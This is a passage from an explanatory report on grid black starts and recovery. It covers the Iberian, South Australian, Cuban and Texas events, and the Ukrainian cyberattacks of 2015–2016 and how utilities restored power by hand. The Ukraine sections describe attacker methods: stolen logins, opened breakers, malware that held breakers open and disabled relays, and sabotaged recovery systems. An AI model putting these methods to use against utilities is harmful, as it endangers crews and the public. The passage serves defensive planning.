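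Spain relied on its neighbours first and added black starts later, while Portugal began with its own two black-start plants, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the expert panel. The Portuguese grid operator, REN, identified the plants as the Castelo de Bode dam and the gas-fired station at Tapada do Outeiro in *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025). Getting the first one going took more than three and a half hours. Operators then reconnected customers in steps of about 5 megawatts, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, which is the block size the 5 percent rule would allow with 100 megawatts running.

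In Spain many of the local black starts failed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's final report, lists failures in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to bring power into all these areas from neighbouring zones. Some black-start units were hard to start. Some islands became unstable because of solar and wind plants that operators couldn't control, and several lines tripped repeatedly.

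Communication failures also slowed the work. The national grid operators could still use their own voice systems, but those of local distribution companies and power plants failed. When control room operators can't reach a plant, they can't find out whether it is ready for power or tell its staff when to expect it.

By about 5 p.m., the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had announced that electricity was back in parts of ten regions, and an hour later it added parts of Madrid and three other regions. But at 7:37 p.m., the trade publication Enlit reported in its live log that Spain was supplying only 5,508 megawatts, about a fifth of what it had lost.

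Operators restored the first fifth of demand in seven hours and nearly all the rest in the next eleven and a half. The average rate was about two and a half times as fast in the later period, which is consistent with restoring demand in growing blocks. Lower demand at night also helped.

heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that people regarded the recovery as a masterstroke for an outage of this size. That seems fair, but Spain had a great deal of help. France sent up to 2,000 megawatts and Morocco 900. Together that was only 11 percent of lost demand, but it would have run the internal equipment of more than 80 plants like the coal plant in the example. Spain also had a mild spring day, and nobody was interfering with the repair.

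Portugal is a closer example of a restart without help. When the line from Spain came back after six hours, Portugal had restored power to only a small part of its customers. If the six failed areas in Spain had been isolated, each would have had to keep trying to restart its own units. The Iberian recovery is therefore good evidence that operators can restore a large country in less than a day when neighbouring grids still have power, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without those neighbours.

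### South Australia, 2016

South Australia's grid collapsed on 28 September 2016 after tornadoes brought down transmission lines, and about 850,000 customers lost power. The national market operator had contracted two power stations to provide black start, but both failed to provide it.

At Quarantine, near Adelaide, a small turbine was supposed to start a larger one, but the switching sequence staff used caused a surge of current large enough to keep tripping a breaker. At Mintaro, the emergency diesel generator that should have started the plant broke down soon after it came on.

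Operators restored power to the state from Victoria instead, over the same interconnector that had tripped during the collapse. The first customers had power again within three hours, and by midnight operators had reconnected 80 to 90 percent of the load that the damaged grid could carry. Some customers in the north waited until 11 October for crews to bypass or repair the fallen lines.

One of the two failures was a machine fault and the other was a procedural mistake. An extra contract would have protected against either. But both backups failed when they were needed, so it is risky for planners to assume that every unit on their list will start, particularly if the list is short.

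### Cuba since 2024

Cuba's grid has no neighbouring grid to draw on and too little reserve, and it collapsed nationwide at least five times between October 2024 and September 2025. Failures at the Antonio Guiteras plant, the country's largest, caused several of the collapses, and a hurricane and a substation fault in Havana caused others.

Cuba's restart in October 2024 took four days. Operators built small islands around diesel engines and gas plants and tried to carry power from them to the big oil-fired stations. The grid collapsed again the next morning, and at least once more before they restored power to most of the country on 22 October.

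Several of the causes would not apply in the United States. Cuba's plants are old, it is short of fuel and parts, and it often can't supply all its customers even on an ordinary day. But the physics of the repeated collapses is the same anywhere. Suppose operators have restored 500 megawatts, and one plant supplies 200 of them. If that plant trips, the island loses 40 percent of its supply, far more than governors can replace. A large grid would lose less than 1 percent of its supply if the same plant failed.

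Political pressure to restore power quickly can make this worse, because each block of customers reconnected uses up reserve. Operators who pause to build reserve will look slow, but they are less likely to have to start over. Cuba's experience also suggests that an attacker could prolong an outage with very little effort, since the failure of one plant at the wrong moment was enough to do so there.

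### How close Texas came in February 2021

Texas nearly had to attempt a black start of a whole interconnection. On the night of 14 to 15 February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants and gas supplies and raised demand for heating. At about 1:20 a.m., the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's balancing authority, began ordering utilities to cut off customers.

Generators kept failing faster than the utilities were cutting demand. At 1:51 a.m., frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many generators in Texas would have disconnected to protect themselves, which would probably have taken down the rest. Frequency reached a low of about 59.30 hertz, just above the level that triggers automatic load shedding. ERCOT ordered further cuts, and frequency climbed back above 59.4 hertz 4 minutes and 23 seconds after it had fallen below that level.

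The controlled outages lasted nearly three days. At the worst point, utilities had cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power during the storm. This was the largest manual load shedding in US history, and it kept the Texas grid from collapsing completely.

If the Texas grid had collapsed, restarting it would have been difficult. Of the 28 generators assigned to black start, counting backups, more than half had an outage, ran at reduced output or failed to start at some point during the storm. The cold affected them as well as the rest of the grid, and many black-start units depended on the same gas supply as the plants that had failed. The state's few direct-current links to other grids could have carried less than 2 percent of its peak demand.

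Bill Magness, then chief executive of ERCOT, said a total blackout could have lasted for weeks. He was defending his decision to cut off millions of people, and ERCOT didn't publish a calculation behind the figure. Spain, with about half the load Texas had that night, restored power in less than a day. But Spain had working plants and could draw on neighbouring grids that still had power. Texas would have had to restart with frozen equipment, falling gas pressure and no power for the electric pumps at many gas facilities. That would probably have taken several days at least. Weeks seems possible if the first attempts had failed, as they did in Cuba.

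Nobody was attacking the grid that night, but an attacker wouldn't need a storm to cause the same combination of failures. If the 28 black-start units shared a flaw in their controls, one attack could disable the grid's normal plants and its means of restarting at the same time.

### How ready the United States is

Nobody has black-started an entire interconnection in the continental United States. After the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, operators could draw power from neighbouring areas and surviving islands. The National Academies call black-start plans "difficult or impossible to practice", since a full rehearsal would mean switching off the grid, so utilities use simulators and test individual pieces.

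NERC's rules require utilities to test each black-start unit at least once every three years. The unit has to start without outside power and energise a bus, the set of metal bars in a substation to which lines and generators connect. It does not have to energise the cranking path, the route that carries its power to the next plant, or start that plant, whose motors are difficult to start. A unit can therefore pass its test even if the region's restart would fail at one of these later steps.

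In 2018, staff from NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviewed nine organisations responsible for restoring power after a blackout. Some had lost black-start units over the previous decade as old plants closed, but all nine said they still had enough and had plans to replace further losses. Those that had gone beyond the required test and used a black-start unit to power the next plant changed their plans because of what they learned.

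The reviewers found that the nine had enough black-start units, but that was three years before the storm in Texas, and having enough units doesn't rule out all of them failing for the same reason. Regulators returned to the question in a 2023 study of the Texas grid, which looked at whether black-start units and the plants they have to start would have fuel in extreme cold.

The National Academies report that NERC has also found utilities' written plans thorough and detailed, but they note that a plan may rely on a particular route that is no longer intact. A sensible test for a utility planning for an attack would be an exercise in which staff must restart the region without either the best black-start unit or the main cranking path.

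The Iberian panel reached similar conclusions about Europe. According to Power Magazine, the panel wants mandatory tests every three years that include running as an island and supplying real loads such as hydro pumps. It also recommends joint exercises for grid operators, distribution companies and power plants at least every three years, and voice links that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. The panel cannot impose these measures.

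Longer battery life for radios and telephones is probably the cheapest improvement on that list. Tests with real loads cost more and can disturb customers, but they would find the kind of failures that occurred in Spain and South Australia.

### Britain's five-day standard

The United States has no legal deadline for restoring power after a total blackout, but Britain will soon have one. It applies to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs the British grid. According to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*, by 31 December 2026 it must have the capability and arrangements to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

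NESO also gives a more exact version of the terms, which measures both targets against peak national demand and applies the 24-hour target to each of seven restoration regions. On a mild night, demand may be little more than 60 percent of the winter peak, so meeting the 24-hour target could mean reconnecting almost everyone. Because that target applies to each region, NESO can't meet it by restoring London and leaving Scotland without power.

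As of early December 2026, the deadline is weeks away and the preparations aren't entirely finished. In its *Assurance Framework 2026–27*, NESO asks network companies and black-start contractors whether they are confident of supplying a first block of demand within two and a half hours of a national outage. NESO says a related change to the Grid Code, the technical rules for companies that use the British grid, will not reach the regulator for a decision until late spring 2027. The group drafting the change considers it desirable but not critical to have it ready by the deadline.

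The standard requires NESO to be able to restore power on this timetable. Only a real blackout would show whether it can, and NESO notes that Great Britain has never had a total shutdown. Spain would have met the British target easily, since it restored 99.95 percent of demand in eighteen and a half hours. Britain would have a harder task because all its links to neighbouring countries use direct current, and many of the older converter stations need a live grid at both ends to carry power.

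The standard is still useful to planners elsewhere. With a deadline for each region, the grid operator has to work out how many black-start units it needs and where, which is more useful than checking whether the present number has fallen. An American version would also have to specify what damage the utility should assume, since nobody could meet a five-day target in a city that had lost its transformers.

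### Restarting from batteries and wind farms

Many of the plants that utilities rely on for black start are old, and some will close. Batteries are the obvious replacement, since they need no fuel delivery and start almost at once. They have already been proven in one role, starting another power plant. In 2017 the Imperial Irrigation District in southern California used a 33-megawatt battery to start a 44-megawatt gas plant beside it.

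Carrying power across a dead network is harder than starting a nearby plant. The inverter has to be grid-forming, and it can't deliver much more than its normal current, even briefly. According to *Autonomous and Distributed Synchronization and Restoration of an Islanded Network of Microgrids*, the requirements of the UNIFI Consortium, a US research programme on such inverters, include staying within the inverter's limits and holding the voltage steady while other equipment connects. The inverter may limit the surge of current by raising the voltage gradually, which engineers call a soft start.

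*Black Start with Inverter-Based Resources* (Burroughs, Klauber and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on real equipment by researchers from Livermore and Idaho national laboratories. They connected a 110-kilowatt battery to 1.75 miles of line and to transformers with about three times the rating of the battery's inverter. The battery energised all of it with a soft start, raising the voltage gradually over several seconds, and its current stayed below 70 amperes. A somewhat larger diesel generator applied full voltage at once, and its current exceeded 200 amperes.

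The researchers then made the battery apply full voltage suddenly, as the diesel had. Its current reached about 350 amperes, five times as much as with the soft start, but the battery still succeeded. It failed when they repeated the test with a 100-kilowatt load connected.

The battery could generally start the network only if the connected load was no more than about a third of its rated power. Once the network was live, the battery could take on a new load as large as its full rating in one step. It also started three motors with a combined 50 horsepower. So a battery restart may need a different switching order from the usual one, in which operators first connect transformers and other equipment that draws a surge, then add most customers.

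The network had three small solar inverters of types used in homes. When the researchers added a 100-kilowatt load, the frequency fluctuated and the two inverters with standard settings shut down. The third, which had wider limits, kept running. Anyone counting on rooftop solar to support a restart would therefore need to check those settings first.

The team also built two islands, each around its own battery, and joined them. This went smoothly when the voltages were in phase. When the team deliberately closed the switch with the voltages 15 degrees out of phase, the surge of current was about twice as large, but neither battery tripped.

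These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence that the method would work at a larger scale. The battery had about a five-hundredth of the capacity of the hydro unit in the example, and the test network had less than two miles of line. If the one-third limit held for larger batteries, starting a network with 35 megawatts already connected would require a battery rated at 105 megawatts. A smaller battery might be enough if operators energised the path first and then added the coal plant's motors one at a time.

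Larger tests have taken place in Britain. The Distributed ReStart project examined whether generators on local networks could restart the grid. In its design, one "anchor" generator sets voltage and frequency for a local island, other small generators join it, and the island then energises higher-voltage transmission lines. In one live test, Burroughs and colleagues note, a wind farm with grid-forming inverters energised equipment at 132 and 275 kilovolts. The wind farm, Dersalloch in Scotland, has a capacity of 69 megawatts, similar to that of the hydro unit.

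Energising a 275-kilovolt network from a wind farm is a real advance, because many small generators can't energise a network at such high voltage. But a wind farm can do this only when the wind blows, and a blackout may come on a calm day. A region that relied on wind for black start would need several sites far apart, or a battery to cover calm weather.

A battery may be nearly empty when the grid fails. Supplying a warm steam plant with 35 megawatts for the four or more hours it needs to restart takes at least 140 megawatt-hours. Many new grid batteries hold more than that, but their owners earn money by charging when power is cheap and selling it in the evening, so they won't hold energy back for a rare emergency unless someone pays them. A black-start contract should therefore require the battery to keep a minimum charge at all times, just as a contract for a diesel unit would require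 a full tank.

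## Restoring power by hand: Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

Most of the restarts described so far relied on operators who could still monitor and control the grid from their control rooms. After cyberattacks in December 2015 and December 2016, Ukrainian utilities had to restore power by hand, and both times customers had electricity again within hours.

### December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, attackers began remotely opening breakers at Ukrainian power distribution companies. Some operators' keyboards and mice stopped working, and they watched as somebody else moved the cursor. Within half an hour the attackers had struck three companies, which supplied the regions around Kyiv, Ivano-Frankivsk and Chernivtsi. About 225,000 customers lost power.

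Most of these details come from ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). ICS-CERT, then the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, took part in a mission that interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations. Attackers had broken into all six, but only three had outages. In a 2021 update to its public alert, ICS-CERT noted that the US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors.

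The attackers had spent months inside the companies' networks. They logged in with stolen passwords and opened the breakers with the companies' own control software. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) counts at least 17 local dispatch centres from which the attackers operated breakers, and concludes that this took a team of people. An attacker with AI agents could assign a separate agent to each dispatch centre.

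The operators tried to stop the attackers, with little success. At 4:10 p.m. one company disabled the administrator account they were using, but the attackers switched to another. The company then shut down its whole SCADA system and finally its remote access. Another company cut off remote access in time to save only one substation.

The attackers also sabotaged the recovery in several ways.

| What the attackers disabled | Effect on the recovery |
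|---|---|
| Workstations and servers | Operators lost their view of the grid |
| Devices that pass commands to substations | Operators could not have closed breakers remotely even with working computers |
| Backup power for a data centre | Computers were due to lose power hours into the outage |
| An internal telephone system | One company lost contact with its regional offices and substations |
| Call centre lines, with thousands of fake calls | Customers could not report outages |

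The flood of calls did more harm than it normally would have because Kyivoblenergo, the Kyiv region's power company, had no working screens to show where power was out. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) suggests that the attackers mainly wanted to frustrate customers with the calls. E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and Robert Lee of Dragos co-wrote the analysis with two others.

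The companies restored power by taking SCADA offline and sending crews to the substations. Kyivoblenergo reported a three-hour outage. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Case Study* (2020) puts the restoration at under four hours, but the laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) gives six. The longer figure probably comes from the Ivano-Frankivsk region, since E-ISAC cites a Ukrainian news report of a six-hour outage there.

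Accounts also differ on the number of substations lost. Kyivoblenergo alone reported losing 30, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts. E-ISAC gave a total of at least 27 for all three companies, which is too low if Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30, and E-ISAC itself suspected an undercount. ICS-CERT, whose team had interviewed the companies, counted more than 50, and Idaho National Laboratory puts the total at roughly 53.

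Getting back to normal took much longer than restoring power. The manufacturer couldn't repair the communication devices that the attackers had corrupted, so the companies had to replace them. More than two months later, staff were still operating the substations by hand.

This blackout was tiny compared with those in the last section. Whitehead and colleagues put the lost load at just over 130 megawatts. Spain and Portugal lost about 240 times as much in April 2025. Even if all of the Ukrainian load had stayed off for six hours, the unserved energy would have been about 0.8 gigawatt-hours.

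### December 2016

Late on 17 December 2016, Ukrenergo, the national grid company, lost power at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The outage cut off 200 megawatts, which Haji's *Industroyer* puts at about a fifth of the capital's consumption. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power in an hour and a quarter.

In 2016 the attackers used malware that could find the substation's equipment on the network and send it commands in its own protocol, so nobody had to click through the controls. With some adjustment, the same malware could work at other utilities whose equipment uses that protocol. According to Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), it kept sending commands to hold breakers open when operators tried to close them. Crews got around this by operating the breakers by hand, which doesn't require the network.

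Dragos expected that an attack using the malware at many sites at once would cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks. That estimate is reasonable if crews can reach the substations and the equipment is intact, but two years later Dragos gave a reason to doubt that both would always be true.

In 2019 the Dragos researcher Joe Slowik argued that the blackout was only the first stage of a more ambitious plan. The malware also contained a tool for disabling protective relays, which the attackers aimed at four of the substation's relays after opening the breakers and wiping computers. Slowik thinks they expected engineers to rush to restore power by hand without noticing that the relays were disabled. A transformer or line could then have carried a dangerous current with nothing to interrupt it, which might also have injured the crew.

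The relays kept working because the malicious data never had its intended effect. Dragos can't fully explain why, but the attackers probably misconfigured the network connection, according to the Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*.

It is fairly certain that the attackers tried to disable the relays, because investigators found the tool, but their motive is an inference. Dragos calls physical damage the "most-likely intention", and SecurityWeek presented the theory as Slowik's belief. The order of events supports this theory, since the breakers were already open and disabling the relays would have added little to a simple blackout. But disabling them would not have guaranteed damage. Closing a breaker without protection is harmless unless there is also a fault or an overload, and large substations usually have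 backup relays.

Utilities should take the theory seriously even if it is wrong about 2016, because a crew under pressure to restore power is likely to skip checks, and an attacker can plan for that. Before closing a breaker, the crew should confirm that the breaker's relays have power, report no internal fault and still have the right settings. A printed list of settings helps, because the attacker may have wiped the server that held the digital copy.

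### The attempts of 2022

Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET reported in April 2022 that they had stopped an attack on a Ukrainian energy company. The attackers had scheduled a new version of the 2016 malware to cut power at high-voltage substations on 8 April.

In October 2022 the attackers had more success. According to the security company Mandiant, they opened breakers at a substation on the same day that Russia fired a wave of missiles at Ukraine's infrastructure, and wiped some of the utility's office computers two days later. Combining a cyberattack with missiles makes it harder to restore power by hand than in either earlier blackout. Crews can't safely drive to a substation during a missile attack, and the people who would reclose breakers may already be busy repairing bombed equipment.

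### Would it work on a more automated grid?

In 2015 the high-voltage grid that fed the three companies stayed on, so power came back once crews closed the right breakers. Power plants on the national grid kept the frequency steady. In 2016 the surrounding transmission grid was still running too. Neither case therefore shows that crews could carry out a black start by hand, when they would have to reconnect customers in small blocks with only a few generators and an unstable frequency.

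The crews also had short distances to travel. The three regions together cover about 19,000 square miles, less than West Virginia. Most American substations have no permanent staff, and some in the West are hours from the nearest depot. Idaho National Laboratory based its case study on a fictional utility that had cut its workforce to save money. The utility had enough line workers for only a few substations at a time, and travel and preparation took an average of three hours per visit. Any utility can replace these invented figures with its own by sending crews out on an ordinary weekday and timing them.

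Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025, which cut off nearly the whole country, suggests that losing remote control can slow recovery even without an attack. Chile's grid coordinator partly blamed the slow restoration on a SCADA failure at Transelec, the largest transmission company, which had to send people to operate substations on site. The coordinator had its own performance to defend, so its account deserves some caution. Most customers had power again by the next morning. Restarting such a long grid would have taken many hours anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the SCADA failure caused.

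None of the Ukrainian companies had a plan for losing control of their systems to an attacker. ICS-CERT attributed their quick recovery to their crews' experience with manual operation. It warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation and would need a proper plan.

American crews still switch equipment by hand during maintenance and after storms, usually with control room operators who can see the result. Far fewer have practised doing it at dozens of substations at once without that help. NERC's standard for restoration plans requires training only for field staff whose tasks in the plan go beyond their normal work. They must receive two hours every two years, which is enough to walk through a procedure once but not to become good at it.

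Ukraine's breakers and transformers were intact, and crews could operate them without the control room. If the attackers had destroyed the transformers, no amount of practice at manual operation would have helped. Newer substations may be harder to run by hand, because the on-site control panel can itself be a computer. In 2015 the attackers wiped the built-in display of at least one substation controller. A utility that buys digital substations should keep a wired switch at each important breaker and check that it works with the computers turned off.

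Perhaps the greatest advantage was that the attack stopped. The attackers opened breakers for about an hour, and nobody reported that they reopened any that crews had closed. They may not have wanted a longer outage. Booz Allen Hamilton's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016) concludes that they probably meant to send the Ukrainian government a message. A more persistent attacker would have had plenty of time to interfere. The companies were still running substations by hand on 19 and 20 January 2016, when hackers sent malicious emails to about 100 Ukrainian organisations, including many energy companies.

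### How to run a grid without SCADA

Control room staff begin with a printed diagram of the grid and a list of substations ranked by importance. On a dead grid, substations on the cranking path come first, or those on the border if a neighbouring area still has power. Substations that feed hospitals and water works usually follow. Crews then set out with keys, printed switching instructions and a radio or satellite phone, since the mobile network may fail when its backup batteries run down.

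At the substation, the crew first switches the controls from "remote" to "local", a setting that makes most breakers ignore commands from the control room. The crew then looks for damage, checks the relays and the station battery, and reports which breakers are open. Control room staff mark the positions on the diagram and should trust these reports over anything still on a screen.

The most dangerous mistakes are energising a line that another crew is repairing and joining two islands whose voltages are out of step. To prevent the first, repair crews lock and tag the switches that isolate their line, and nobody may remove a tag without the crew's agreement. Operators also give switching orders one step at a time, and the crew member repeats each order and waits for the operator to confirm it before acting. Joining islands safely requires an instrument at the breaker that compares the two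 voltages, so the control room should choose a substation that has one.

After the breakers are closed, operators still need to know voltages and power flows, which SCADA normally collects every few seconds. If crews at 60 substations each need two minutes to read out their figures and have the operator repeat them, one round takes two hours, and by then the first readings are nearly useless. Getting fresh readings every half hour would take four operators on four radio channels. Utilities can reduce the work by taking regular readings only from the few substations that best indicate the state of the grid and having the others call when something changes.

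Some jobs are too fast for people, so protective relays, automatic load shedding and governors have to keep doing them without the network. In normal operation, a central computer sends power plants new output targets every few seconds, and operators can't replace that with telephone calls. Instead, one plant can correct the frequency, and operators can phone the others when that plant is close to its limit.

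Operators also lose the software that checks every few minutes whether the grid could survive its next failure. They can do some of these checks on a laptop that has never been connected to the network, if someone types in the readings. Otherwise they have to leave wide margins, for example by loading lines to only half their capacity. Operating by hand may therefore leave some customers disconnected even when there is enough generation to supply them.

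### Official advice on operating alone

The advice governments issued in 2026 focuses on disconnecting control networks before an attacker can use them and keeping the service running afterwards. When CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance *CI Fortify* on 28 July, it recommended physical isolation as the most effective option and described the other methods as temporary measures for organisations that can't yet physically isolate their networks.

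In their guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), CISA and other agencies ask utilities to decide in advance which customers matter most and how much power they need. If a military base needs 20 megawatts, for example, the utility would work out the smallest set of equipment that can deliver it. This also limits the number of substations that need crews. A utility that can staff only 40 of its 400 substations needs to choose those 40 in advance.

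Each stage of disconnection should have its own trigger, set before a crisis. The 2015 attack supports this, because the company that was still deciding at 4:10 what to disconnect had been under attack for about 40 minutes. The guidance also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems together. Testing them one at a time can miss a case where two isolated systems each depend on a third.

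A grid company may be unable to isolate itself completely if its substations are spread over a region and connected through a telephone company's network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises such operators to treat that network as hostile, use separate devices to encrypt everything that crosses it, and plan for losing it. Encryption keeps intruders from reading or altering the data, but it can't maintain the connection if the telephone company's network fails, so a utility still needs its own radios or people at the substations.

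Outside help may also run short. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA advises operators to plan for a crisis in which internet, telecommunications and vendor connections are unreliable, and to practise replacing systems and "the transition to manual". The law firm Crowell adds in *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* that some recovery procedures depend on a licensing server. A utility's backup software could fail to start because it can't reach the vendor to confirm the licence. The same few vendors serve many utilities, so in a widespread attack most utilities would have to wait for a vendor's engineer.

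Computers isolated from the internet miss security updates, and staff have to carry files in on USB drives, which may be infected. The machines that scan those drives also fall out of date. These problems could become serious over the Australian Signals Directorate's three-month target for isolation, which is one reason it also asks operators to be able to rebuild vital systems quickly.

The guidance covers networks in more detail than staffing. It advises operators to consider how they will work in isolation for an extended period but leaves staffing decisions to them. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires about four full-time workers, or five allowing for sick leave and holidays. Staffing 50 substations this way would take about 250 people.

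Small utilities will probably need help finding such gaps, and some of that help is disappearing in the United States. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that CISA is ending six free assessments. Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition for industrial cybersecurity, blamed severe budget cuts.

### How many substations crews could restore

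Suppose an attack opens breakers at 5,500 American substations, a tenth of the total, and utilities can send out 1,000 crews. If each visit takes two hours including travel, the crews would need 5,500 ÷ 1,000 × 2 = 11 hours to visit them all.

Now suppose that after every pass, half of the substations that crews have just restored go down again. The crews make 5,500 visits, then 2,750, then 1,375 and so on, which adds up to 11,000 visits and 22 hours. More generally:

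hours = (substations ÷ crews) × hours per visit ÷ (1 − share redone)

| Share redone after each pass | Total visits | Two hours per visit | Three hours per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,500 | 11 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Half | 11,000 | 22 hours | 33 hours |
| 80 percent | 27,500 | 55 hours | 82.5 hours |
| 90 percent | 55,000 | 110 hours | 165 hours |

Reducing the share of repairs that crews must redo from 90 to 80 percent saves as much time as doubling the number of crews. If attackers can undo every repair, no number of crews is enough to restore power.

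The Ukrainian recovery allows a rough check on these figures. At two hours per visit, 53 substations take 106 hours of crew time. To finish in three to six hours, the companies would have needed 18 to 35 crews, or roughly one for every two or three substations. The American example has one crew for every 5.5 substations. Matching Ukraine's ratio would take around 1,800 to 3,700 crews.

The calculation leaves out several things that would slow the recovery. It assumes that crews can work for 22 hours or longer, but in practice utilities would need a second set of crews to relieve them. It also assumes that crews are spread evenly across the country. Utilities normally lend each other workers after a storm, but they may refuse if they expect to be attacked next, and visiting crews don't know the local equipment.

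Station batteries also limit how much power crews can restore by hand. If the batteries last eight hours, crews making two-hour visits would reach 4,000 substations in time but find dead batteries at many of the other 1,500. Recharging a station battery can take up to 24 hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Crews could bring portable generators if the utility has enough.

A collapsed grid would take longer to restore by hand, because crews would have to wait to close breakers until power reached them along the cranking path and operators were ready to reconnect another block of customers. A crew might spend six hours at one substation and operate breakers a dozen times.

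On the other hand, many of the 5,500 substations may matter little. If 500 of them carry the lines that link power plants with the largest cities, 1,000 crews could restore those within two hours, with crews to spare, provided the surrounding grid is still on. Planners should count the substations needed to restore the first half of demand and the crews who live within an hour's drive of them.

Crews can also make repairs harder to undo by leaving the controls on "local". The attacker then can't open the breakers through SCADA, although relays with altered settings might still trip them. The control room can't operate the breakers remotely either, so somebody has to stay at the substation or drive back for every later change. If each crew stays at the substation it has restored, 1,000 crews can cover only 1,000 substations.

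## Restoring power while the attacker is still in the network

Crews may have to return to a line they have already restored after a cyberattack, because an intruder who is still in the network can open the breaker again. After a storm, they can repair a line and move on to the next one. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*, Brian Lynn, who trains grid operators at PJM, compares restoring power during an attack to "repairing the damage from the hurricane while it's still on top of you."

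An intruder can also mislead the people doing the repairs. A screen might show that a substation has power when it doesn't, so nobody sends a crew and the area it supplies stays dark. Walter Weiss, who ran the main US research programme on this problem, gives that example in *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A caller posing as a control room operator could also tell a crew to close a breaker on a line that others are repairing.

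### Cleaning a substation and reconnecting it

Staff first isolate the control network and cut each substation off from the others. They can then link the clean substations through a separate emergency network. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021) describes one that Janak, Chee and colleagues built for DARPA. Crews bring a weatherproof box with a small computer, network switches and telephones to each substation. The boxes connect to each other automatically over radio, fibre or any other available link, without using the internet. Staff connect a substation's equipment to this network only after inspecting it.

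Next, staff need measurements they can trust, and the safest come from instruments that don't rely on the grid's own computers, such as a voltmeter at the substation. If a screen shows an open breaker, but the line beyond it has voltage and no other source feeds that line, the breaker is closed. Staff can also check readings against each other. A substation stores almost no energy, so if meters show 100 megawatts coming in and 60 going out, either another line carries the missing 40 or a reading is false.

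Technicians then erase the controllers and reload their software and settings from copies stored offline. The copies have to be older than the break-in, which may have happened months before the blackout. A utility that keeps only last week's backup could reinstall the malware.

Checking the result is difficult. Technicians can compute a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with a printed value. A matching hash proves the copy is good, but an infected controller may not be running that copy. In 2021 DARPA reported that grid devices had no built-in way for investigators to examine them, and that a team led by the research institute SRI International was designing a port for this. Until devices have one, technicians can at least test how they behave. They isolate the line, then operate the breaker and feed a test current into the relay to see whether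 it trips at the right setting.

Finally, operators reconnect one substation at a time and watch its data traffic before adding another. A clean device may be reinfected almost immediately if it connects to an infected one, according to T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020). Adding sites one by one also makes it easier to tell where a new infection came from.

### Clean first or restart first

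Restarting before the computers are clean gets power to customers sooner, but the attacker may cut it off again. In the earlier example, a region lost 10 gigawatts and crews needed four days to restore it. If an attempt collapses after two days, customers will have gone without 360 gigawatt-hours in that time. Keeping everyone disconnected for those two days while crews clean the computers would deprive customers of 480 gigawatt-hours, so a failed attempt is better than waiting just as long.

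Cleaning is worthwhile only if it prevents enough failures. Suppose every attempt made without cleaning has the same chance of collapsing at the halfway point, and cleaning guarantees success. Cleaning first then loses less energy if the chance of failure is above this value:

break-even chance = cost of cleaning ÷ (cost of cleaning + cost of one failed attempt)

A failed attempt may also wreck equipment. Suppose one in ten failed attempts destroys a transformer supplying 500 megawatts, and the utility can't replace or bypass it for a year. That would be a loss of 4,380 gigawatt-hours, so the risk adds 438 gigawatt-hours to the expected loss from each failed attempt.

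| Time spent cleaning | Unserved energy while cleaning | Break-even chance, no risk of damage | Break-even chance, with risk of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 240 gigawatt-hours | 40 percent | 23 percent |
| 3 days | 720 gigawatt-hours | 67 percent | 47 percent |
| 7 days | 1,680 gigawatt-hours | 82 percent | 68 percent |

On these numbers, an early restart looks better than many security specialists would like, at least when cleaning takes a week. But the numbers leave out some of the harm done by a failed restart. Each collapse drains station batteries, uses up fuel at the black-start units and tires the crews. On the other hand, cleaning may miss something, which makes it less useful than it appears in the table.

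Operators can avoid much of the dilemma by cleaning the cranking path first. If a region has 300 substations and cleaning them all takes three days, cleaning the 20 on the path takes about five hours at the same pace. Other teams can clean the rest while the first power plants start.

Operators can also keep the restored islands apart. FERC (2017), the US energy regulator, asked eight grid organisations how they would restart without SCADA. They said it may be safer to keep running separate islands until they know they have dealt with the cause of a cyberattack. With four equal islands, a collapse in one would cut off a quarter of the restored load. But each island has less inertia and reserve than the joined grid would, and the same malware could still be present in all four.

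Operators have probably restarted too early if breakers move without an order, a site fails twice with no fault on its lines, or someone logs in with a disabled account. They should then stop adding customers and cut the affected site's data links, but they can leave its power on if a crew is there to keep the breakers on local control. Too much caution is harder to notice. If inspectors have found nothing at dozens of substations while hospitals run short of fuel, the delay is probably doing more harm than the attacker would.

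### The Plum Island exercises

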